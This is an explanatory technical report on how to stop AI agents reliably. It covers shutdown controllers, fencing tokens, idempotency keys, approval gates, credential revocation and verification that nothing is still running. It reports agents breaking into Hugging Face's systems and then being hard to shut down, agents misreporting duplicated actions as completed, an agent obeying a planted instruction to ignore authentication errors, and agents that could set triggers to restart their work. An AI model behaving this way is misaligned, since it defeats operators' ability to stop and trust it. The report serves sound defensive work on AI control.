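Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes coordinated shutdown, which combines records of agents' work with a set order for shutting it down. Lu designed it for environments where developers test AI agents, but ordinary deployments leave the same kinds of work behind. The environment records everything an agent starts, delegates or schedules, together with the permissions used, and agents can't alter the records. When someone orders a stop, a controller uses the records to cancel running and pending tasks, switch off schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and settings that could restart the work.

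The order matters most for work that begins when an agent's regular signal, or heartbeat, stops. Such triggers are often a sensible precaution. The shop might keep a standby payment agent that takes over when the main one has sent no heartbeat for 30 seconds. If the operator kills the main agent at 10:00:00, the standby starts at 10:00:30, finds an unfinished refund and issues it, so stopping the main agent causes the payment.

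Lu's controller therefore disables the trigger before it stops the agent. If the service has to continue, a trusted replacement takes over first. An operator who begins by cutting off the agent's network access needs to take the same precautions, because that may also interrupt the heartbeat.

A misbehaving agent could deliberately set up a trigger of this kind, and the controller can disable only the triggers it can find. Incomplete records also make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks. After the shutdown, an independent verifier looks for running processes, pending tasks and permissions that still work. In an emergency, the verifier waits until after the stop to avoid delaying it.

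Lu reports no test of this design, which covers only activity that the operator still controls. At the refund desk, it would record the translation task and send the cancel request, but it couldn't verify what happened inside the other company.

### Stopping agents without knowing whose they are

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Early accounts suggested that one or two agents were responsible. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the research institute METR later found that about 700 had taken part in the attack and about 1,200 had exchanged messages. An operator who relied on the early accounts and stopped only two agents would have left hundreds running.

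Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes an intrusion into the company's systems to an autonomous agent system. The legal scholar Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the company had halted the intrusion without knowing where it came from. A victim in that position can shut agents out of its own systems, but it can't end their runs or ask their operator to do so. Perez warns more generally that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

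According to Perez, OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents. In OpenAI's chronology, those four days run from the disclosure on 16 July to 20 July. The intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI recognised its agents' part in it about a week after it ended. The two companies made the connection partly by comparing credentials. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response.

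OpenAI then needed several rounds to shut everything down, even though the agents were running on its own systems. On 20 July, its staff terminated six pods that the agents had created and blocked the evaluation from running again. By 23 July, they had reported that all work involving that family of internal models was shut down. Six days later, OpenAI found one more version of the model still in use and shut that down too.

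## How can actions be blocked after a stop?

An operator who finds and stops every agent still can't recall the requests those agents have already sent. Kleppmann (2016) mentions an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. If that happened to the payment agent's refund order, the operator could kill the agent and confirm that its control group was empty a minute before the order reached the payment provider. The provider, or a checkpoint directly in front of it, can still refuse the order using a check that engineers call a fence, but only if the order carries something that links it to a stopped run.

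### Leases

A lease gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed using them for computers that keep local copies of shared files. In the paper's example, a workstation takes a ten-second lease on a program file and can use its own copy for that long without asking the file server. When someone tries to install a new version, the server first asks every leaseholder for approval. If a leaseholder is unreachable, the server waits for that lease to expire before allowing the installation.

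At the refund desk, the payment agent could hold a ten-second lease on the coat complaint and keep renewing it. If the agent's machine became unreachable, the operator could stop the agent by blocking the next renewal and waiting for the lease to expire. An expired lease ends the agent's right to act but leaves its process running, whereas under Nelson's deadlines each machine kills work that has run out of time.

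The holder must treat the lease as shorter than it is:

`usable time = time granted − message delay − allowance for clock error`

If the agent allows 0.1 seconds for message delay and 0.5 seconds for clock error, it can use a ten-second lease for 9.4 seconds. If its clock runs slow, or the server's runs fast, by more than the allowance, the agent may keep acting under a lease that the server has already given to another agent. Clock errors in the other direction only cause extra renewals.

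A bigger weakness is that the agent has to check its own lease. Kleppmann points out that a program can freeze at any moment, including between its last check and the request that follows. For example, some language runtimes pause a program to clear unused memory, occasionally for several minutes. When the program resumes, it sends the request even if the lease expired during the pause.

### Fencing tokens

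Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that goes up every time the lease service grants a lease. The worker attaches its number to every request, and the service that accepts requests refuses any number lower than the highest it has already processed. With two payment workers and a provider that checks tokens, this could happen:

1. At 10:00:00, worker A gets a ten-second lease on the coat complaint, with token 33.
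2. At 10:00:02, worker A checks its lease, which is valid, and freezes just before sending the refund order.
3. At 10:00:10, the lease expires.
4. At 10:00:12, worker B gets a new lease with token 34 and orders the $240 refund. The provider pays it and records 34.
5. At 10:01:00, worker A wakes and sends its own order with token 33.
6. The provider compares 33 with 34 and refuses the order.

The numbers have to increase with each new lease. Kleppmann's main objection to Redlock, a locking method for the Redis database, is that its random values don't show which lease is newer.

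Worker A's order fails here because an order with a higher number arrived first. If the operator had stopped worker A without starting a replacement, 33 would still be the highest number and the provider would pay. A stop button that relies on fencing tokens therefore has to obtain a new number itself, and the service that accepts orders has to record that number before the dashboard shows "terminated". The shop also can't make an outside payment provider use its numbering.

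### Idempotency keys

Some payment providers offer a related protection called an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver can recognise a repeat. If Stripe, for example, receives a second request with the same key and details, it returns the original result without charging the card again.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how much agents need such keys, using nine models and 25,930 simulated tasks. In some tasks, a request timed out but took effect 90 seconds later. After a timeout, a careful agent checks whether the action happened and repeats it only if it didn't. Li proves that this check is unreliable while the request may still be in transit. A lost request and a late one look the same to the agent, so an agent that always finishes the job must eventually resend in both cases. If the original then arrives, the action happens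 twice.

Waiting before the lookup solves the problem only if someone knows the longest possible delay. When Li's delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still produced duplicates in 16% of tasks.

The six strongest models repeated an action in 0.5% of tasks where only the confirmation was lost, but in 56% of tasks with a late request. For the four models that Li tested both with and without keys on every action, keys reduced the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent their first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried, for instance by adding "-retry1" to it.

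When software resent requests automatically, the share of tasks done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The refund desk's background service also resends requests automatically, so its orders need keys. The shop also can't rely on the agent to report a double payment, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated something.

The standard version of Li's simulated services accepts keys for two of the 11 kinds of action that are unsafe to repeat. Li suspects that many real services do worse.

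A key ensures that the customer gets the $240 at most once. After a stop, the operator wants the customer to get nothing, but a first order that arrives late with a valid key still goes through. To block it, the system must check the order's run against a list of stopped runs.

### Wait, leak or ask

Khan, whose tests found actions slipping past approval gates, argues that any framework of a certain kind needs such a check or has to give something up. The argument makes two assumptions:

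- Several branches of one step can run at the same time, and each can complete its effects independently.
- An approval gate pauses only its own branch, and nobody can answer it until the step returns control to the program that called it.

Suppose one branch is waiting for approval of the refund while another is about to send the confirmation email. If nothing makes the email wait for the decision, it can go out during the pause, which is a leak. If the framework's own schedule makes it wait, effects queue behind the gate and no longer run in parallel. The remaining option is for a component outside that schedule to hold each effect until there is a verdict on that effect, which Khan calls mediated admission.

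Khan's claim that the result holds for every run is slightly too strong. Some frameworks can return control while a branch is still working, so a slow email might happen to go out after the decision. The argument still shows that nothing prevents a leak, and a safety case requires a mechanism that does.

The first assumption doesn't hold for an agent that carries out one tool call at a time. The standard agent in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, discards all but the first call in each model reply, so no other action from that reply can run. The second assumption doesn't quite fit Temporal, which can deliver a decision while other branches are still running. But even a quick rejection applies only to the refund's branch, so the email still goes out.

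The argument does not settle where the admission check should be, and Khan acknowledges that a framework could include one. The argument also covers only approvals, but a thread that outlives a cancelled run can cause a late effect even when there is no parallel branch.

### SoundGate

Khan's own admission check, SoundGate, is a small program that runs separately from the agent framework. A wrapper around each tool submits the effect to the gate and performs it only if the gate returns "release". The submission contains the run's identifier, a key that names the effect (such as "refund:order-5512"), and a note of whether the effect needs approval.

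The gate stores four sets: cancelled runs, released effects, rejected effects, and pending effects that await a decision. It checks each submission in a fixed order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, the gate refuses the effect.
2. If the gate has already released this effect for this run, it refuses the effect as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the effect, the gate refuses it.
4. If the effect needs approval, the gate holds it. Otherwise the gate releases it.

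With these checks, the gate holds an effect that needs approval until someone approves or rejects it, never releases a rejected effect, releases each effect at most once per run, and releases nothing for a run after that run is cancelled. A hold doesn't pause the rest of the run, so the lookup agent can keep reading records while a refund waits for approval.

The coat refund could reach the gate like this:

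1. At 10:00:00, the payment agent submits the refund. It is above $200 and needs approval, so the gate holds it.
2. At 10:00:20, the operator sees the courier's photograph and presses stop. The dashboard sends a cancel request to the gate, which adds the run to its cancelled set and drops the held refund.
3. At 10:00:21, a leftover thread submits the refund again. The gate refuses it at the first check, and no order goes to the provider.
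4. At 10:00:40, a manager who hasn't heard about the stop approves the refund. The gate refuses this too, because the run is in the cancelled set.

Suppose the manager approves the refund at 10:00:19, one second before the stop. The gate replies "release" and can't take that back. Khan acknowledges that the gate can't recall an effect already in flight at an outside service. But the gap opens as soon as the gate replies, before the order is sent. If the thread freezes for a minute after receiving the release, like Kleppmann's worker, it will send the order long after the dashboard has shown "terminated". The shop could narrow the gap by having the gate send the order itself, so that no agent code runs between the verdict and the request, but only a check at the provider would close it.

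The fence also applies only to the cancelled run. SoundGate lets different runs use the same key so that one run's rejection doesn't block another's legitimate work. When the hourly job opens a new run for the same complaint, the gate treats that run's refund as new.

The choice of key matters as much here as in Li's experiments. A key built from the order number stays the same when a framework repeats a step. If the key is instead an identifier that the framework generates anew for each attempt, the gate can't recognise the repeat.

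If the gate is unreachable, the wrapper must refuse the effect, so a broken gate stops all refunds. The gate can log cancelled runs and released effects to disk so that these records survive a crash. It doesn't save held effects, but this is safe because a resubmitted refund goes back on hold.

### Results, proofs and tests

Khan also ran the live-model experiment with the gate. No effect happened during an approval pause in any of the 1,200 runs, compared with 215 without the gate. For each of the four models, zero leaks in 300 runs is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 1.3%. The wrapper can't act without a release, so this result was expected and mainly confirms that the parts work together in a real framework.

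Because a gate that refused everything would also have prevented every leak, Khan tested whether this one let approved changes through, using 20 shop tasks from τ-bench with automatic approval. The gate released all 20 changes that the agent submitted and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in tasks that typically took more than half a minute. In a separate load test, saving decisions to disk raised the median to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. The experiment did not include the time a person takes to approve a refund, which will matter far more.

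The evidence for the gate's decision logic is unusually strong. Computer-checked proofs show that the safety rules hold in a mathematical model of the logic for any number of runs and effects. A model checker also searched all 74.8 million states of a small version and found no violation. These results apply to the model rather than the program a shop would install.

To check that the program matches the model, Khan ran both on the same 12 million random operations, and their answers never differed. Another tool ran the real code through every possible ordering of two threads in a few small scenarios. These tests are thorough, but they don't prove that the program always matches the model. The proofs also don't cover the network code, the disk log or an optional version that runs on three machines.

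Khan fixed two faults that the work exposed. One let an agent resubmit a held refund with the approval requirement switched off. The gate released the refund but left the old entry pending, so a later approval would have released it again.

### Complete mediation

The gate can block only the effects that pass through it. Complete mediation means that every effect passes through the gate. Khan's proofs assume this condition, which must be established for each deployment.

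A wrapper is the easiest way to start. Khan's takes 22 lines of Python and needs no changes to the framework. But if a developer forgets to wrap a tool, its calls bypass the gate without an error message. Khan provides a program that searches source code for unwrapped calls, but it misses indirect calls and calls inside third-party libraries.

The wrapper also has to go around the background service's own call to the provider. If it instead covers the step in which the payment agent hands an order to the service, the gate releases the order into a queue, and the service can still send it after a stop. With the wrapper at the provider call, SoundGate would reject the service's second attempt as a duplicate even if the first got lost on the way, and an honest customer might never get a refund. The shop could depart from Khan's rule and let the service resend when the gate returns "duplicate",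 using the same idempotency key at the provider, and give up when it returns "cancelled". Because the gate checks for cancellation first, a stop would end the retries.

A network restriction catches tools that developers forget to wrap. Khan used two Linux features: a private network that contains only the gate, and small programs in the kernel that refuse connections to any other address. An unwrapped payment tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it. But the restriction misses effects that leave the process by another route. The email agent could write its message to a queue on disk, and the mail server, which has its own network access, would send it. Khan's confined tests used scripted stand-ins for the model, whereas a live agent needs a connection to its model, which the shop would have to allow separately.

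A system-call filter can close those other routes. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file or a connection, and the filter refuses the kinds the program shouldn't make. Khan had an unwrapped tool try to write a file, open a local connection to another program and create shared memory. The filter blocked all three attempts, which had succeeded without it. Another Linux feature, Landlock, can then permit writing in one chosen folder, which must not be the mail server's queue.

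The filter can't determine what an action means. According to *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, the kernel receives calls such as "connect" and "write" but not "send email", so kernel checks work best as a backstop. *ContractWarden* (2026) adds that standard Linux filters don't by themselves express rules that depend on earlier steps, such as a ban on sending data out after reading a certain file. *AgentBouncer* (2026) recovers some of the meaning by pairing a system-call filter with a proxy that decrypts web traffic and reads the requests. For raw connections, the AI model that judges them receives only the destination and port number. The filter's limits matter less if its only job is to force effects through SoundGate, where each submission names the refund.

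A gate's coverage is easy to overestimate. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate built into an operating-system kernel. An early version of the paper reported that all 123 paths from agents to the system went through the gate. A rebuilt test found 59 paths, of which the gate covered 43, and the author withdrew the earlier figure.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) instead has the target systems reject changes from anyone who doesn't hold the broker's credentials. At the refund desk, only the gate would hold the payment token. A forgotten tool could still reach the provider, but the provider would refuse its order.

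### Fixing frameworks, changing engines or taking turns

Fixing the frameworks would spare operators from running another program whose failure halts every refund. Some frameworks already prevent repeated actions after a pause. For approvals, however, Khan's argument also applies inside a framework, so its developers would have to make effects wait or build their own admission check. A company that uses several frameworks would depend on the developers of each one to make the fix and keep it in later versions. Khan regards such fixes and the external gate as complementary.

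Khan recommends a durable workflow engine such as Temporal for new systems, but moving an existing agent to one means rewriting how it runs. Temporal also lets neighbouring actions run while an approval is pending. Khan therefore tested it with the SoundGate wrapper, which held a neighbouring action during the pause and blocked it after a rejection.

Running effects one at a time may be the best simple remedy for a small refund desk. Lookups can still run in parallel, and waiting to send the email until the refund has gone through would add a few seconds per complaint. If the manager rejects the refund, the email never goes out. But running effects one at a time doesn't stop a leftover thread or a command already in transit, so the stop button would still need a fence.

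## How is an agent's authority withdrawn, and how can anyone prove it is gone?

A fence in front of the payment provider protects only that provider. The refund desk's agents also hold credentials for an email service, an order database and perhaps a translation company. To end a run's authority everywhere, the operator has to withdraw those credentials, then check whether anything the run left behind can still act without them.

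### Why a credential outlives its process

A token is a string of characters. The payment provider checks the string, and it usually can't tell whether the program that first received it is still running. If the payment agent's process stops at 10:00 and its token expires at 10:45, any program with a copy can issue refunds for another 45 minutes. The background service that resends orders may have a copy, and so may a saved checkpoint or a crash report.

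A company withdraws an employee's access when the person leaves, but it has many more reasons to withdraw an agent's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists finished tasks, cancelled workflows, leaked credentials, poisoned memory and changes of prompt or model. It describes four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. A retired agent loses its access, but its identity record remains, so a shop, for example, can still look up which agent issued a refund.

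### What OAuth revocation does

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to online services. An authorization server issues an access token, which accompanies each request, and a refresh token, which lets its holder obtain new access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the request that withdraws either kind of token early.

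The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. If a server can't revoke access tokens, revoking the payment agent's refresh token stops the agent from renewing its access token, but the current one works until it expires.

The effect of a revocation also depends on how the payment provider checks tokens. With some tokens, the provider checks each request with the authorization server, so a revocation applies to the next request. Other tokens are self-contained, and the provider can verify them without contacting the server. This is faster and works during an outage of the authorization server, but the provider won't learn of a revocation unless someone builds a separate channel to report it.

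A successful reply to a revocation request is weak evidence that an agent's authority is gone. The server returns the same code whether it revoked a live token or received one that was already invalid. Suppose the payment agent renewed its access token at 9:55 and the dashboard still has the old, expired one. The stop button sends the old token and gets a success code, but the new token keeps working. The server also revokes a token only for the client that received it, so the stop button needs the payment agent's own client credentials. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that some servers may learn of a revocation later than others.

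*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft as of February 2026, proposes a single request that revokes all of a user's tokens and makes the user log in again. The operator would not have to track down each token, but if every refund run acts under one user account, using this request to stop one run would stop them all.

Revoking a token, even promptly, stops only later uses of that token. Zhu and Wang point out that it can leave in place tokens derived from the revoked one, permissions other services have cached, work a provider has already accepted, and effects that never depended on the token.

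### How much can happen before a credential expires

Giving tokens short lifetimes limits the damage without requiring any message to arrive. The limit follows from two quantities. Suppose someone revokes a credential, but the services that accept it don't find out and keep accepting it until it expires. An agent with a maximum rate of action can then do at most:

`actions after revocation ≤ action rate × remaining validity`

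In the worst case, a credential is revoked just after it is issued, so its remaining validity is its full lifetime. The rate has to include every copy, so if ten sub-agents share a token, each of them counts separately.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) considers an agent that performs 100 actions per tick, a unit of simulated time. With a 60-tick authorization lifetime, the agent can perform 6,000 actions after revocation. A person making one request per tick could make only 60, which helps explain why lifetimes that suit people are too long for agents.

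Parakhin's alternative is a credential with a fixed number of uses, such as 50. When the uses run out, the agent has to ask the issuer for a new credential, and the issuer refuses if it has revoked the permission. The agent can therefore perform at most 50 actions after the revocation, however fast it works. But a limit on uses sets no time limit. If the payment agent has ten uses left and sleeps for three weeks, all ten still work when it wakes. An issuer can set both limits, and the smaller one then applies:

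`actions after revocation ≤ min(uses left, action rate × time left)`

A payment agent that orders a $240 refund every two seconds could order 1,800 refunds, worth $432,000, on a fresh one-hour token. If the token were limited to ten uses, the agent could pay out only $2,400. One-hour tokens are not unusual. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, gives 15 to 60 minutes as the range for OAuth access tokens. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found that tokens used with A2A are sometimes valid for hours, because the protocol's guidelines recommend short lifetimes but do not enforce them.

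Parakhin simulated four ways for an agent to lose a revoked permission, in three scenarios with ten runs each. The table gives the average number of actions the agent took after the revocation.

| How the permission ends | Fast sales agent | Chain of bank agents | Agent that suddenly misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer notifies the agents | 500 | 14.9 | 108 |
| The agent checks at intervals | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
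| The credential expires | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| The credential runs out of uses | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The sales agent's results match the formulas exactly because the simulated agent acts at a constant rate. This match confirms that the simulator follows the formulas, but it can't show how a real system would behave. Notification still allows 500 actions because the notice takes five ticks to arrive.

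In the bank scenario, the limit on uses did slightly worse than expiry. The credentials expired at tick 120, only 20 ticks after the revocation at tick 100, while a 60-use credential lasted a long time because the agents acted in only about half of the ticks.

Parakhin reports a 184-fold improvement over expiry in the third scenario, but this ratio depends on the set-up. The credential had a lifetime of 3,000 ticks and the simulation ended after 300, so the credential never expired. The ratio would have been larger with a longer simulation and smaller with a shorter credential lifetime. Checking at intervals did best in this scenario because the next check happened to come soon after the revocation.

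The simulations had at most ten agents and no network failures. Renewal also adds overhead, since agents must contact the issuer for 2% of actions with 50 uses per renewal and for 10% with ten. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could devote its remaining uses to the most harmful actions available, and that revocation doesn't remove what an agent has already read.

The limit applies to each credential separately, so agents that delegate can exceed it in total. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent with permission to buy one item that hands the job to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one item. Both stay within their limits, and the customer gets two items. To prevent this, the system has to keep one total for the whole task, and each agent has to reserve its share in an indivisible step before it buys.

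### Credentials that need regular renewal

Deochake's design makes a sub-agent's credential depend on a signal from its parent, much as Lampson's refinement made remote work ask its parent for more time. With the recommended settings, it would work like this at the refund desk:

1. Every ten seconds, the orchestrator signs a heartbeat that contains the number of the current ten-second interval.
2. The payment agent attaches the latest heartbeat to each request and signs the whole request with its own key.
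3. The service that receives the request checks both signatures and compares the heartbeat's age with its own clock. It already has the orchestrator's public key, so it doesn't need to contact anyone.
4. If the heartbeat is too old, the service refuses the request.

When the operator stops the orchestrator, the heartbeats stop too, and every sub-agent soon loses access. No stop message has to reach them. The longest possible delay is:

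`longest delay = maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error`

With a maximum age of 30 seconds and an interval of 10 seconds, this comes to 40 seconds plus any clock error. The interval is added because the service counts age in whole intervals.

In one experiment, Deochake killed the orchestrator of five GPT-4o-mini agents while they were continuously making tool calls. With ordinary OAuth tokens, the agents made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds that Deochake recorded, and the tokens still had almost an hour left. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. The agents made about four calls per second in both cases, so the whole difference came from the time limit, as the exposure bound predicts. At that rate, the OAuth tokens would have allowed about 14,000 calls before they expired.

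Deochake also planted an instruction telling an agent to ignore authentication errors and carry on. The agent obeyed, but all ten of its calls failed.

The guarantee depends on accurate clocks. In another test, a service whose clock ran 30 seconds slow accepted requests for 70 seconds instead of 40. A service whose clock runs fast makes the opposite error and refuses agents whose parent is still running. Lost heartbeats occasionally cause the same error. When a simulated network dropped 10% of them, services refused 0.15% of legitimate requests. An attacker who copies the orchestrator's signing key can produce heartbeats indefinitely. The only remedy is to tell every service to stop trusting the key, which requires the network connection that the design otherwise avoids.

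An outside payment provider would also have to add the heartbeat check to its own software. Until it does, the shop could put the check in a gate that holds the provider's real token.

### Revoked at the centre, accepted at the edge

Many systems place a gateway in front of each group of tools and let it keep a copy of the agents' permissions, so that it doesn't have to ask the issuer about every call. A revocation is then complete only when every copy has changed. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

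1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sender puts a notice in its queue.
3. A receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver checks the notice and stores it durably.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the agent and sends a receipt.
6. No further effect gets through during a set observation period.

The researchers built a system of 16 machines with eight gateways and two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. They blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways and left everything else working. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the first four stages succeeded. The gateways still connected to their receiver refused all 113 calls, but the disconnected gateways accepted all 112 of theirs, and every accepted call changed a real file or database. The same thing happened in all 30 rounds, and again in 30 rounds on a second set of machines. Once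 the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused all 225 calls.

The figure of 112 out of 225 follows from how Liu and colleagues divided the calls between the receivers. It shows that permissions can still work after a revocation has been stored, but does not measure how often this fault occurs.

A second experiment used a live agent on ten tasks, each tried twice under each condition. After a revocation that reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls, and all of them failed. When the revocation reached only the receiver, the agent made 344 calls, which all went through, and 145 effects followed. The agent seems to have given up soon after a refusal, which suggests that refusing calls also reduces how many the agent attempts. But the experiment tested only one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which completed very few of its tasks.

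Liu and colleagues also tested rules for declaring a revocation complete, using eight cases they designed. The revocation was complete in only one of them. A rule that relied on stored notices was wrong in seven cases, and one that relied on the gateways' receipts was wrong in five. A receipt doesn't show what an agent did before the gateway changed. The researchers' own program waits for the observation period to end and also checks the files and databases. It made no errors on these cases, but its result covers only the gateways on its list and the period it observed.

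### When cancellation, revocation and exit all succeed

Zhu and Wang's counterexample, in which a queued message and a reservation survive a shutdown, shows why even perfect revocation wouldn't solve the problem. At the refund desk, for example, the payment agent might reserve $240 with the provider at 9:59:50 and queue a message telling the background service to confirm the reservation. At 10:00:00, the operator presses stop. The runtime acknowledges the cancellation, the authorization server revokes the token, and the kernel reports that the process has exited. At 10:00:05, the background service confirms the reservation. The provider checked the token when it made the reservation and doesn't check it again, so the customer gets the money.

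An independent check at 10:00:03 would have found no live processes or working tokens. Zhu and Wang's protocol instead traces authority from the original grant that permitted the work. Each grant has an epoch number, as in Nelson's reincarnation method, and everything done under the grant carries that number.

Retirement begins with a cut, an indivisible step in which a central ledger retires the coat complaint's epoch 7 and moves on to epoch 8. The ledger also fixes the list of services that the work could have reached and the list of handovers between them that began under epoch 7. From then on, nobody can issue new credentials or delegate further work under epoch 7. But the cut changes only the ledger, so work that already has permission can still reach the provider.

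Each provider therefore installs its own fence against epoch 7 after it learns of the cut. If the payment provider's fence takes effect at 10:00:03, it refuses the background service's confirmation at 10:00:05, even though the reservation came earlier. A confirmation at 10:00:02 would have gone through, and the provider would then have to issue a receipt for that payment. Only the order of events in the provider's own log matters, so the shop's clock and the provider's don't have to agree.

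*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar check. Every request carries the epoch number under which it was authorised, and the service refuses the request if the current number is different. The number changes only when the agent's permissions change, so a routine review that leaves them unchanged doesn't interrupt work.

### Messages in transit

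Fences can miss work that is passing from one service to another. Suppose the mail server checks its list of unsent messages and finds it empty. A moment later, the email agent hands the server its last message, then checks its own list at 10:00:04 and finds that empty too. Both checks are accurate, but an email is on its way to the customer.

Computer scientists faced this problem long before AI agents. In *Termination detection for diffusing computations* (1980), Dijkstra and Scholten consider a job that starts on one machine and spreads as machines pass subtasks to one another. In their method, each machine eventually returns a signal for every message it receives. It records who sent the message that first gave it work, and returns the signal for that message only when it has nothing left to do and has received signals for all the messages it sent. The whole job has ended when the first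 machine is idle and has received all its signals.

If the refund desk used this method, the orchestrator could confirm that no agent was working and no message was in transit between them. If an agent crashed before signalling, the orchestrator would wait forever, but it would never falsely report that the job had ended.

Zhu and Wang borrow the idea of accounting for every message, but they track authority instead of activity, because a reservation can still cause a payment after the agents go idle. Their protocol gives each handover a unique identifier and requires exactly one recorded outcome: the receiver accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired at an enforced deadline. If the receiver accepted it, the resulting work is added to the list of things to close. The protocol matches identifiers instead of comparing totals, because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the totals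 equal.

### A worker with two authorities

The protocol also must not stop an agent that still has valid work under another grant. Suppose the lookup agent is fetching the courier's photograph for the coat complaint, and the finance team has separately authorised the same lookup for a fraud review. Either grant alone permits the lookup. But if the complaint's grant ends and the agent carries on without switching to the finance team's grant, it is using an authority that no longer exists.

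Zhu and Wang's system records each combination of grants that would be enough for a piece of work, and which combination the agent is using. To continue, the lookup agent has to "rebind", or move to the other grant. In one indivisible step, the system checks that the fraud review's grant is current, attaches the lookup to it and issues a receipt. The lookup must stay the same, so the agent can't use the change to gain wider access.

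A $240 refund is different because it needs both the complaint's grant and a manager's approval. If someone retires either one, the refund can't continue.

### Three verdicts and the meaning of silence

After the fences and the accounting, a verifier gives one of three verdicts:

- Not quiescent: the evidence shows that something can still act or that the accounts don't balance, such as an open job, a handover with no recorded ending or a payment accepted after the fence.
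- Indeterminate: the verifier knows of no such problem, but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.
- Quiescent: every service on the list has installed its fence, and the verifier has accounted for all the work and every handover.

A known problem takes priority over missing evidence, so the operator is told about a live refund order even while another service is unreachable. The verdict can still be quiescent if the provider accepted a refund before its fence, provided there is a receipt.

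The indeterminate verdict exists because some services can't show whether work remains. Suppose the translation company offers no fence, no enforced deadline and no way to list outstanding work. It may have deleted the refund confirmation, or it may be going to send the email in an hour, and the shop sees the same thing either way. If the shop's verifier returns "quiescent", it is wrong when the email is still to be sent, and if it never returns that verdict, it withholds a correct one when the confirmation has been deleted. Zhu and Wang prove that no method can avoid both errors using only what the shop can see. Liu and colleagues give a similar proof for notices that never get past a receiver.

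Waiting helps only if there is a limit on how long a reply or an action can take. Without synchronised clocks or a limit on message delays, a machine can't tell whether another has died or is just very slow. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that, under these conditions, no method can guarantee that machines will agree on even a simple decision if one of them may fail.

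A timeout therefore must not count as success. If the shop waits 30 seconds for the translation company and then records "terminated", the record shows how long the shop waited but nothing about the email. Zhu and Wang also reject as proof a majority vote, a run of failed retries, and an agent's own assurance that it has stopped.

When an expiry is enforced, as with Nelson's deadlines, elapsed time is enough to show that authority has ended. If the payment provider cancels unconfirmed reservations after 15 minutes, the shop can treat a reservation as cancelled after that time plus the largest possible clock error. Deochake's heartbeats use the same principle. When an orchestrator goes silent, the service refuses its sub-agents, whether or not the orchestrator has crashed. If it hasn't crashed, the service may refuse a legitimate refund, which the shop can issue later.

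The drawback of this strictness is that one service that never responds can leave a shutdown indeterminate forever. The operator can still telephone the translation company or close its account, but can't change the verdict without new evidence.

### How well Zhu and Wang tested the protocol

Zhu and Wang wrote a program that implements the protocol and ran it through 17 scripted cases, all of which ended as they had specified in advance. In the five most informative cases, a worker process schedules an effect, acknowledges a cancellation and then tries to carry out the effect anyway. The effect went through in both cases with cancellation alone and in the one case with a cut but no fence. The program rejected it in both cases with a cut and a fence. The timing was the same in all five, so the fence explains the different outcome.

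The program also refused late effects after a restart and late effects from a second process that had opened the ledger before the cut. Two cases with missing evidence correctly stayed indeterminate.

A separate checking program agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then gave it 44 corrupted records, such as one with a handover moved to after the cut, and it rejected them all. They had recalculated the checksums, so the checker couldn't rely on a mismatch and had to find the inconsistency in the events themselves.

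These tests were small and ran locally, with a file as the ledger and entries in that file as the "effects". They involved no payment provider, MCP server or A2A agent. Zhu and Wang also chose the cases, the expected outcomes and the corruptions, so the perfect scores show that the program does what its designers intended in situations they anticipated.

Their proof that the protocol never wrongly reports quiescence covers far more situations, but its assumptions are demanding. The list of services must be complete, every effect must pass through a fence, and each provider must keep honest records of what it accepted and when. The refund desk could meet these conditions for its own queues and background service. It would also need fences and receipts from the payment provider, which may not offer them. Without them, the correct verdict on the $240 would usually be indeterminate.

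## What can bring a terminated agent back?

A quiescent verdict covers only what the old run left behind, so it can be correct even when the shop's hourly job is about to start a new run. Much of the software around agents is designed to resume stopped work. Most of it can't distinguish a crash from a deliberate stop, because both leave an unfinished job with no process working on it.

### Six routes back

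Suppose the operator kills the payment agent in the middle of the coat refund. Any of these could resume the work:

- Supervisors: Erlang's supervisors and Linux's systemd can start a new copy of a program that dies.
- Controllers: Kubernetes starts more copies when fewer are running than someone has declared.
- Queues: a job queue typically hides a job while a worker handles it, and deletes the job only when the worker acknowledges finishing it. A killed worker never does, so after a set time the queue hands the job to another worker.
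- Checkpoints: a runtime that saves an agent's progress can load the last save and continue from there.
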